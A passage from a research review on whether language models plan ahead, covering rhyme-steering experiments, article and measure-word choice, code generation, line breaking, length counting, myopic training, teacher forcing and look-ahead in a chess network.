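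The edit did change the words in between. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest, steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than lines randomly sampled from the model's own probabilities did. The larger models therefore respond to the new rhyme before the last word, but on this measure their changes don't make the rhyme much easier to reach.

### What the studies still disagree about

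Some of the dispute is about definitions. In Qwen3-14B, for example, all three studies found that editing the end of the first line, or the cue itself, changes the rhyme the model writes. Maar and colleagues count that as forward planning and the regeneration result as successful backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also accept the forward planning, but they require the early representation to produce a line that suits the new rhyme, and they don't find one. Ma and Rui note that patching at the newline has no effect, and say that the model relies on the rhyme word throughout. They don't examine the words leading up to the rhyme, and their prompts supply the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so those words couldn't adapt to the new rhyme.

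Ma and Rui's definition of a planning site is also looser than the one they apply in their conclusion. Under their stated definition, the cue would be a causally active planning site in most of their models, but they treat an effect at the cue as looking back and an effect at the newline as planning. Maar and colleagues don't make this distinction. This explains most of the difference between "universal" and "only Gemma 3 27B", since the two teams agree on which of the models they both tested can be steered at the newline.

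Two studies tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B for backward planning and got conflicting results. Maar and colleagues find that the steered lines favour the new rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen find that they hardly do.

Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. It removes the first line, so even a faint hint of the rhyme in the second line can raise the rhyming rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line, with the new sound active in it, so the model can rhyme by looking back whichever second line it has. A faint hint would add little to that, though a strong one should still have shown up, because steering alone produced the new rhyme in well under half of cases. Both results could therefore be correct if Qwen3 prepares slightly for its rhymes, perhaps in the last two or three words, but rhymes mostly by looking back.

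That reading also fits the two heads in Gemma 2 9B, the late circuit in Qwen3 and the "say X" features. If it is correct, Maar and colleagues are right that the effect is widespread, but "planning" often means setting up a short phrase. However, Maar and colleagues steered with averages of whole activations, while Hanna and Ameisen used a partial set of features. The less complete edit could also have produced lines less well adapted to the new rhyme.

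Ma and Rui's word pairs, such as "fright" and "fear", would make a better test, because a model could write second lines on much the same subject after either word. Researchers could then remove the first line and cut more and more words from the end of the second, letting the model finish it each time. If the model still produced the right rhyme more often than chance with five words cut, it must have begun to prepare for the rhyme at least that early. If the advantage disappeared once two or three words were cut, the model was probably looking back.

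## Do models look ahead under constraints of grammar, layout and code?

In verse, open-weight models seem to prepare mainly for the last few words before a rhyme. Grammar can require looking ahead by a single word. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant", and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". A model that reliably picks the right article must therefore already have some information about the noun. Line breaks, computer code and instructions about length create similar dependencies. These dependencies have an advantage over poems as tests of planning, because an error such as "a accountant" is easier to identify than a mismatch between the middle of a line and its rhyme.

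### The article before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. About three-quarters of these require "a". They measured recall, the share of cases requiring a given article in which the model wrote it. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 in every model, but this shows little, because a model can get a perfect score by always writing "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Recall of "an" rose steadily with size and passed 0.8 only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

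Two other tasks have the same structure:

| Choice | Example | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an" (accountant) | "an": above 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters |
| is / are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is" (1) | "is": perfect from 8 billion parameters |
| el / la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" → "el" (pulpo, octopus) | "la": never above 0.6 |

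The small models can do the arithmetic in the is/are task. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the right number, including when the verb was wrong, as in "there are 1 dog". But they fail to use the number in time to choose the verb.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are already active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They activate other features that make "an" more likely as the next token. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found something like this last step in 2023, when they described a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes "an". The link back to "accountant" is the important addition, because such a neuron doesn't show by itself why the model chose "an".

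To test that link, Hanna and Ameisen edited the features for the planned word. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither edit had much effect where the right article was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the noun mainly to override it. The two mid-sized models had far fewer of the planned word's features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. They can apparently use the noun to choose the article but often don't represent the noun early enough.

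The edits might also work because the "accountant" feature points partly toward the token "an" and so promotes it directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all the model's other features frozen, which left only direct effects on the output. Zeroing the feature then did less harm, and multiplying it by five hurt as often as it helped. Much of the feature's influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those for "an".

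One could still object that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, like a word made of several tokens. Writing "an" would then be no more a sign of planning than writing the first syllable of a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models behave the same way with "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible unit. Also, when they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time. If article and noun formed a fixed unit, the wrong article should have made the noun very unlikely. But the task does need very little planning, because the noun comes immediately after the article, which is the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows.

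The mechanism works better in some languages than in others. In Spanish, the models had few active features for the planned noun, and editing them had little effect. Those features responded to the English word, which has no gender and so can't determine the choice between "el" and "la". Qwen3 is better at Chinese, where a number before a noun requires a measure word, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In a test with ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. The direct effects alone were about half as large, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

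### Steering toward a different answer

Maar and colleagues looked for the same dependency in 23 models. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and computed a steering vector for each pair from 13 questions per noun. They then added the vector at a single token near the end of a new question. In every model, steering made the other noun more common in the answers, and the articles shifted to match. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, although in some Llama and Qwen models it worked best at the question mark. When a question clearly pointed to one noun, steering toward the other produced that noun only a fraction as often as a question about it did.

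This result is ambiguous in a way that the rhyme experiments aren't. The two nouns in a pair always take different articles, so the vector may contain the difference between "a" and "an" as well as between the nouns. It could change the article directly, and the article could then determine the noun. This is especially plausible for the neutral questions, which either noun could answer. A good control would write the other article into the answer without steering and count how often the noun changes.

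Maar and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a smaller test of "is" and "are", using Gemma 3 27B. A typical question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer beginning "Now there". Steering from 3 toward 1 at the question mark produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. When they wrote "is" into the answer themselves, Gemma never continued with "1", so the wrong verb can't explain the wrong number. They take this as a sign that the vector contains the planned answer.

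The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. It had only ten questions for each answer, and on the question about the keys, steering produced "is" 93% of the time. If that was one of the ten, it accounts for nearly the whole average. Steering in the opposite direction produced "are" 53% of the time but never the answer 3, so the verb often changed without the number. Other models may also react differently to a wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B tended to write "1" after a wrong "is". Their experiments are better evidence of planning here because they edited features for the answer itself and checked how the effect reached the verb.

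Maar and colleagues also found that the attention heads that carry information about the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head seems to matter most. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that models learn planning piecemeal, developing separate mechanisms for different tasks and learning the common tasks first.

### Planning in code

Code can make a token depend on something much further ahead. Nainani and colleagues looked for such cases in Gemma-2-2B, using short Python exercises from MBPP, a standard collection. Their method first isolates the features that explain the model's next token, then keeps those that favour a token the model will write later, so they don't have to guess the later token in advance. A feature counts as planning if suppressing it early removes the later token and changes the tokens leading up to it. If the feature affects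 the later token only from the position just before it, they say the model is improvising. They give no verdict if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense.

The researchers studied the first 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model solved. By these criteria, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11, leaving 36 without either label. They found no clear rule for when it planned and when it improvised, and it sometimes switched from one token to the next. It only improvised on the carrot couplet.

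In one exercise, the model has to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. It writes a comma after the list's name because it is going to add an instruction to sort by element 1 (Python counts from 0). The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so its code sorted the list by the wrong element.

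In another exercise, the model had to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. It started with "digits.sort()", and just before it wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 already favoured "sort". When this feature was suppressed, the model started with "max_num =" and never sorted the digits. This is plausibly a case of planning, in which the model names the list first because it is about to sort it.

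A third example suggests that the criteria are too lenient. The task is to compute the *n*-th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model opens the first bracket because it already plans to write the "2" in "*n* + 2", and they trace this plan to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the words "n-th tetrahedral number", so no activation there can depend on which number the model has to compute. Suppressing the feature led to a wrong program, so the feature affects the result, but it can't represent a plan for this formula. It's unclear how many of the 13 cases have the same problem.

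The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 exercises in the improvisation group but only 7 of the 13 in the planning group. According to Nainani and colleagues, the base model already plans but sometimes picks the wrong target, and instruction tuning improves the choice. For the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. The planning exercises may just be harder, which would explain the lower score without any difference in planning.

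### Will the next word fit on the line?

Emails, court rulings and source code often break their lines at a fixed width, and language models learn to imitate this. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. In their main example, lines can hold 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the right next token is a newline. If the line were about element 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

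The prompt doesn't state the width, and Haiku sees tokens rather than letters. Gurnee and colleagues describe how it decides:

1. In the early layers, features track how many characters the current line already has. At each newline, other features record how long the finished line was.
2. Attention heads compare these two numbers. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and together they give a good estimate of the characters left.
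3. Late in the network, this estimate meets the features for the word that Haiku is about to write. If the word is too long, "break" features make a newline more likely and the word less likely. If the word just fits, other features make a newline less likely.

The last step amounts to checking whether *i* − *j* ≥ 0, where *i* is the number of characters left and *j* is the length of the next word. The model represents *i* and *j* in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91.

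Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the role of the character count by editing it inside Haiku. Changing the count before "aluminum" changed whether Haiku broke the line, and deleting it made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. The evidence that the next word matters is less direct. In the attribution graph, a "say aluminum" feature is one of the two largest inputs to the main break feature, and across many texts the break features are active only when the next word is too long to fit. Replacing "aluminum" with "tin" inside the model would test this directly.

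If the account is right, Haiku outputs a newline because of the word it will write next, just as it would with the article "an". The prediction seems to depend mainly on the word Haiku rates most likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku doesn't appear to shift probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit on the line.

The character count matters in an open model too. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B misplaced line breaks by an average of 13.5 characters, for widths of up to 300 characters. When they trained the model to represent the character count more cleanly, without training it on line breaks, the error fell to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. However, copying the cleaner count into the original model didn't reproduce the improvement, so the training must have changed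 something else.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether this counting passes through the representations that the Jacobian lens reads. While the model continued a wrapped passage, the lens showed no numbers. The researchers then used the lens's directions to change counts in the forties to counts in the sixties, and the line still broke in the same place. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. Results were similar across eleven passages. The model therefore seems to use the count in a form that the lens can't read, and to turn it into number words only when a task needs them. The lens alone would not show why the line ended where it did, though it may well show the coming word, which this test did not cover.

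### Required words, fixed lengths and forbidden words

A prompt can also specify both the final word and the sentence length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For lengths below 11 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the requested number of words. At 24 words, the median error was still less than 4 words.

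To find out how the model keeps track, they paired prompts that specified the same last word but different sentence lengths. They stopped the longer sentence just before the point where the shorter one would have ended. Then they replaced the activation at "-word" in the instruction with the one from the shorter sentence's prompt. The model's score for "telescope" rose sharply, as if the sentence were about to end. The patch worked from about layer 4 to layer 18, where three attention heads read the length from that token. One head is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output grows steadily as the last word approaches.

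This explains how Llama determines when to finish, but not whether it chooses the earlier words to lead up to "telescope". Dunefsky and colleagues couldn't test that, because they used only pairs of sentences that were identical up to the point of the patch. The prompt also supplied the target, so Llama didn't have to choose one.

The same heads count down even when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a text contains several random strings of equal length, Llama stores that length at the mark that closes each string. Dunefsky and colleagues took texts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activations at those marks with activations from texts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. The heads compare length and position much as the line-breaking heads in Haiku do, and they also help to format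 tables and predict the end of a tweet. Models may therefore share a mechanism for counting down, though they seem to choose rhymes and articles through different mechanisms.

*LARFT* (2026) reports that probes can predict a response's length from the activation at its first token, starting at about layer 10, and treats this as evidence of planning. But the models were following instructions about length, so the probe may only be detecting the instruction.

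Forbidden words require less foresight, because a model can often avoid them one token at a time by making each one unlikely whenever it comes up. Banned letters and acrostics also require less foresight. In an acrostic, the model can choose each initial letter when it starts the line. Looking ahead mainly helps the model avoid dead ends where only a forbidden word would fit.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open-weight models play the game Taboo in Italian. The player describes a word without using five related words, which the card lists. When the models didn't know about the ban, only about a quarter to a third of their descriptions happened to comply. These are the compliance rates for four ways of enforcing it:

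| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Program blocks forbidden tokens | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Program checks each word and backtracks | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Steering away from the forbidden concepts | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

In the second and third rows, a separate program enforces the constraint. It either sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero from the start or checks each word after the model finishes it and, if the word is forbidden, goes back and has the model generate a replacement. Other decoding programs explore several continuations and keep the best one. Such systems can produce text that looks planned even if the model inside them never looks ahead, so their results are not evidence of planning in a forward pass.

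Written reasoning raises a similar problem. Given only the instruction, gpt-oss-20b complied much more often when it reasoned first, but it could have used the reasoning to draft and check a description, which would be explicit planning.

The general claim that language models cannot plan text under constraints of this kind is out of date. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, can write a short sentence to an exact length with a given last word. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could not plan under such constraints. They had asked it for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, and the last line was ungrammatical. They blamed the way the model writes, one word after another with no chance to revise. Many current models reason before they answer, so they can work out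 the last line of such a poem before they write the first. Their finished text is therefore a poorer guide than GPT-4's was to what a model can plan in a single pass.

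## How far ahead do models prepare, and why does next-token training teach them to?

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token. At the newline after "grab it", that token is "His", so having "rabbit" ready seems not to improve the score. Haiku represents "rabbit" there anyway because of how training decides which weights to change.

### How a later word trains an earlier activation

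The *loss* on a token of the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The training program then computes the *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the total loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

Suppose the training text contains the carrot couplet, and at "starving" the model gives "rabbit" a low probability. That prediction depends partly on information that attention heads copied from the newline, so the gradient of the loss on "rabbit" flows back through attention to the newline's activation and the weights that produced it. If a different activation there would have made "rabbit" more likely, training pushes the weights toward producing that activation, even if it doesn't help predict the next token, "His".

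Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a double sum. Let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at token *i*, and ℓⱼ the loss on the prediction it makes at token *j*. The model uses the same weights at every token, so their effects add up:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ, over all *j* ≥ *i*

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at token *i*, while the terms with *j* > *i* change what the model computes at token *i* to improve later predictions.

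### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

An early activation can be useful later for two reasons. In what Wu and colleagues call *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it is irrelevant to the current one. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to serve later ones too.

To tell these apart, they trained models without the terms in which *j* is greater than *i*, a method they call *myopic* training. Later tokens can still attend to earlier activations, and training still adjusts how they read those activations, but it no longer changes the earlier activations to improve later predictions. If a myopic model does as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough. The difference in loss between the two, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps.

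They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number *x* and a switch *z*, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ · [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) · *x*ₙ

The answer is the current number when the switch is off and a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. A two-layer model can compute each sine in layer 1 as the number arrives, then add up the ten stored values in layer 2. If it waits until the switch is on, it has to compute all ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder for a network of the same size. The current number's sine never helps with the current answer, so the model can learn to compute it only from the losses on later answers.

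The normally trained models learned the task, but the myopic ones didn't. When *p* was 0.3, the loss divided by *p* was 0.003 for the normal model and 1.03 for the myopic model, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The gap was still large (0.096 against 1.10) when *p* was 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never used. In the normal models, probes could detect the current number's sine after layer 1 but the earlier numbers' sines only after layer 2, as we would expect if the models store the values and then add them.

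On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the present token, reading a normal model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit. Preparing for later predictions raises the normal model's loss on its present ones by only 0.02 (third row). Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size relies mainly on breadcrumbs.

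They then compared normal and myopic training in the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap grew with size. But they started from models that had already been trained normally, because their dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The growing gap may partly reflect how hard it is to retrain a large model in one short run.

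A small myopia gap is weak evidence against planning, because some planning helps with the present prediction. For example, a model needs to represent "accountant" to choose "an" before it, and the loss on "an" is enough to teach it to do so. This representation would be a breadcrumb under Wu and colleagues' definitions, but it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. Models can learn to plan in the same way from any text whose writer chose early words to suit later ones. If a poet wrote "like a starving" to set up "rabbit", a model that anticipates "rabbit" will predict "like" better.

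Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, put this in a formula. The probability of the next token *x* is an average over all the continuations *s* that could follow the prompt:

P(*x* | prompt) = ∫ P(*x* | *s*) P(*s* | prompt) d*s*

This shows why anticipating whole continuations can help even if only the next token counts. But it is true of any probability distribution over texts, so it doesn't show that a network computes the average by representing those continuations.

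The clearest candidates for pre-caching are representations that the model stores well before they affect any word, such as the rhyme sound that Gemma 3 27B stores at the newline. These would have little effect on an average over all tokens, because very few tokens in ordinary text complete a rhyme.

### When the training text gives the answer away

Training also works against planning. A model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones, a method called *teacher forcing*. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this can stop a model from learning to plan at all.

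Their example is a graph in which several paths lead outward from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The only hard choice is the first step, since every later node has just one connection leading outward. An easy way to make that choice is to trace the path from the goal back to the centre and then write it in reverse.

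With teacher forcing, the model sees the correct first node when it learns to predict the second, so it only has to look up which node comes next. The same shortcut works for nearly all the remaining nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the loss on these nodes and its gradient are close to zero, so the model loses the training signal that could have taught it to trace the path.

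That leaves the loss on the first node, which is hard to learn from alone. If tracing the path takes *l* operations, each chosen from *C* candidates, there are *C*ˡ combinations. A single wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, so getting most of the operations right doesn't help. Under these assumptions, training has to search an exponentially large space with no signal of partial progress.

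Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such graphs: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture. All three fit the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, even when it didn't lead to the goal.

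Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. The first had the models write the path backward from the goal, and even those trained from scratch could then solve the task. The second replaced the correct earlier nodes with identical placeholders, which made the cheat impossible. Most models then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. They learned the later nodes first, as we would expect if they were working back from the goal.

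The graph task shows a different problem from the familiar objection that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. But such a model may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks its output and backtracks could recover it. Backtracking can't do this in the graph task because the model hasn't learned a plan.

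Ordinary text is much more varied than these graphs, and much of it requires looking only a word or two ahead, which is easier to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing also produces stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings, but they didn't test this. Rhyme is a closer parallel. During training, the model sees the correct words leading up to a rhyme, so by the last word it can look back at the cue and find a word that rhymes and fits. That shortcut reduces the need to prepare the rhyme at the newline, and may help explain why most open-weight models seem to look back.

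### Would training on whole responses strengthen planning?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete response and receives a reward *R* for it. A simple version changes the weights in the direction

(*R* − *b*) · Σₜ ∇ log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token the model wrote and *b* is a baseline such as the average reward. The same reward applies to every token, including the first. If the model opens a line in a way that no rhyming word can finish, a low reward for the couplet makes that opening less likely. The model also has to continue from its own earlier words, so the Clever Hans cheat no longer guarantees success. It is therefore plausible that reinforcement learning strengthens planning.

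The graph task shows why this might not happen. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct first node for every graph, while a reward shows only whether the model's own choice was right. A model that can't learn to trace the path when given the correct answers is unlikely to find it easier with less information. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write out its plan as text, which would make hidden planning less necessary.

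*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives direct evidence of planning in a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network learned by reinforcement and had no built-in planning procedure. Probes could read plans from its activations, and editing those plans changed its moves. The plans emerged during training at about the same time as the network began to play better when given extra time to compute.

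For language models, the closest evidence is the advantage of instruction-tuned models over base models in the rhyme and code experiments. But instruction tuning usually includes supervised training on example answers as well as reinforcement learning, so those results don't isolate the effect of reward. A direct test would be to run the same interventions on a model before and after reinforcement learning.

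### How far ahead, and along how many paths?

On ordinary text, probes can no longer recover exact words by about eight tokens ahead, but how far ahead a model prepares may depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared tasks that need different amounts of foresight. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3, some to predict the next token and others to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Both kinds generated text one token at a time.

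They avoided probes, which can learn to solve a task themselves. Instead they trained a separate network to compress a whole block of activations into one code from a fixed list. One code, *A*, summarises everything the model computed while reading the prompt, except in the last layer. Another, *B*, summarises the last layer's activation when the model chooses a particular later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

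I(*A*; *B*) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [ p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*)) ]

The absolute values depend on the compression, so only comparisons within one experiment are meaningful.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. Training on several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly. In the other task, finding a path through a graph from a fixed start to a fixed goal, the information stayed high for later tokens, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backward from the goal.

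Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, which made it possible to ask whether a model keeps an alternative open. For graphs that the model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct path the model did *not* take and about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that it revealed more about the unused correct path:

| Training | Accuracy, 4-node paths | Ratio | Accuracy, 6-node paths | Ratio |
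|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92% | 7.60 | 60% | 1.45 |
| Several tokens | 88% | 6.29 | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, and they are much higher on short paths. So the models seem to represent more than one solution before they start writing, much as Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit". Training on several tokens made a clear difference only to accuracy on long paths. If the decoy also leaves from the start node, as it seems to in the paper's example, a model that chose among the three paths at random would be correct up to two-thirds of the time. The next-token model's 60% accuracy may therefore be little better than guessing, as we would expect from Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument.

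Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The prompt contains the whole graph, so the prompt's activations could carry information about a path the model hasn't yet worked out. Comparing the correct path with the decoy helps, because the decoy's connections are in the prompt too. But a model could also favour the correct paths by picking out connections near the goal, without comparing complete routes. The researchers didn't edit any activations, so it isn't clear whether the models use the information about the alternative.

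Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, measured how much a longer planning horizon would help. They gave a small GPT-2 a separate planner that predicts what kinds of sentences will come next in a Wikipedia article. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) fell from 25.56 with a plan for one sentence to 25.35 with five, but only to 25.32 with ten. They attribute the levelling off to uncertainty about distant text. A better planner might gain more from looking beyond five sentences.

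### Do plans become firmer as a model writes?

Yan and colleagues propose that how far ahead a model plans also changes during a response. A prompt written by a person differs from text the model would produce, so the model's predictions are uncertain at first and rely on general expectations. As the model's own text accumulates, its predictions become more certain and its plan changes less. Even a model that can plan well would then revise its early plan, which makes that plan a poor guide to later tokens.

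They tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for 60 guesses at the heights of random people in the UK. They ran 69 such lists with different starting values and used a linear regression to predict a number from the activation eight tokens earlier. The share of variance the regression explained rose over the list, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

This is weak evidence of planning. The models always chose their most likely token, which often leads a language model to fall into a repeating pattern. If that happened here, the later numbers would follow from the earlier ones, as in the series 0, 2, 4, 6, and a regression on the previous numbers alone might predict them as well as the regression on activations. The regression on activations also had thousands of values to fit only 69 lists, so it needs testing on lists it wasn't fitted to. Yan and colleagues don't describe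 comparing the two regressions or testing on new lists.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models 64 numbers from a bell curve and asked for 64 more. The first numbers the models wrote were often too low, and later ones moved back toward the true average. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. The researchers then showed the models their own 64 numbers and asked for another 64, expecting a smaller initial error. Llama's first number improved to 9.4 when the true average was 10. But across all the averages they tried, it moved significantly closer to the true value at three and significantly further away at two. Qwen's first number didn't change significantly at any of the seven.

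So the false first steps are real, at least in this task, but it is less clear that the unfamiliar prompt causes them. A wrong first number also doesn't necessarily mean the model planned badly, since it may have misjudged the average. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may behave differently.

### Chess networks that represent their own later moves

Chess is a better setting for finding longer plans, because a move is often good only because of the move that follows it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but they turned the search off, so the network chose each move in one pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats the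 64 squares of the board like tokens.

Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, they patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the destination square of the first move have obvious reasons to matter. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

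They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often moves information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Deleting the head's link between those two squares had a much larger effect than deleting its other 4,095 links together. A small probe identified the square of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

These results are stronger than most results for language models because they show that a particular later move affects the present choice, and partly show how. But they come from puzzles chosen to require looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and can process several lines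 of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

Leela's training also favours looking ahead more than a language model's does. Leela learned to match the moves that a search program preferred after trying out many continuations. The correct answer for the present move therefore takes later moves into account, so the loss on that move is enough to teach the network to look ahead. Training on human text has a similar effect only where the writer planned ahead and the plan affected the next word.

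A network can find the correct move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded moves from Leela's middle layers and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output didn't. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and Leela tended to play something quieter. When the researchers steered the network away from safe positions, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. If language models behave the same way, a researcher could find a real plan in the middle layers that later layers override.

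### How much computation fits in one pass?

However far ahead a model looks, it has to finish the work within a fixed number of layers, and a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows the order of such steps in one example. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps, which required it to add 4 and 17, double the result and add 7.

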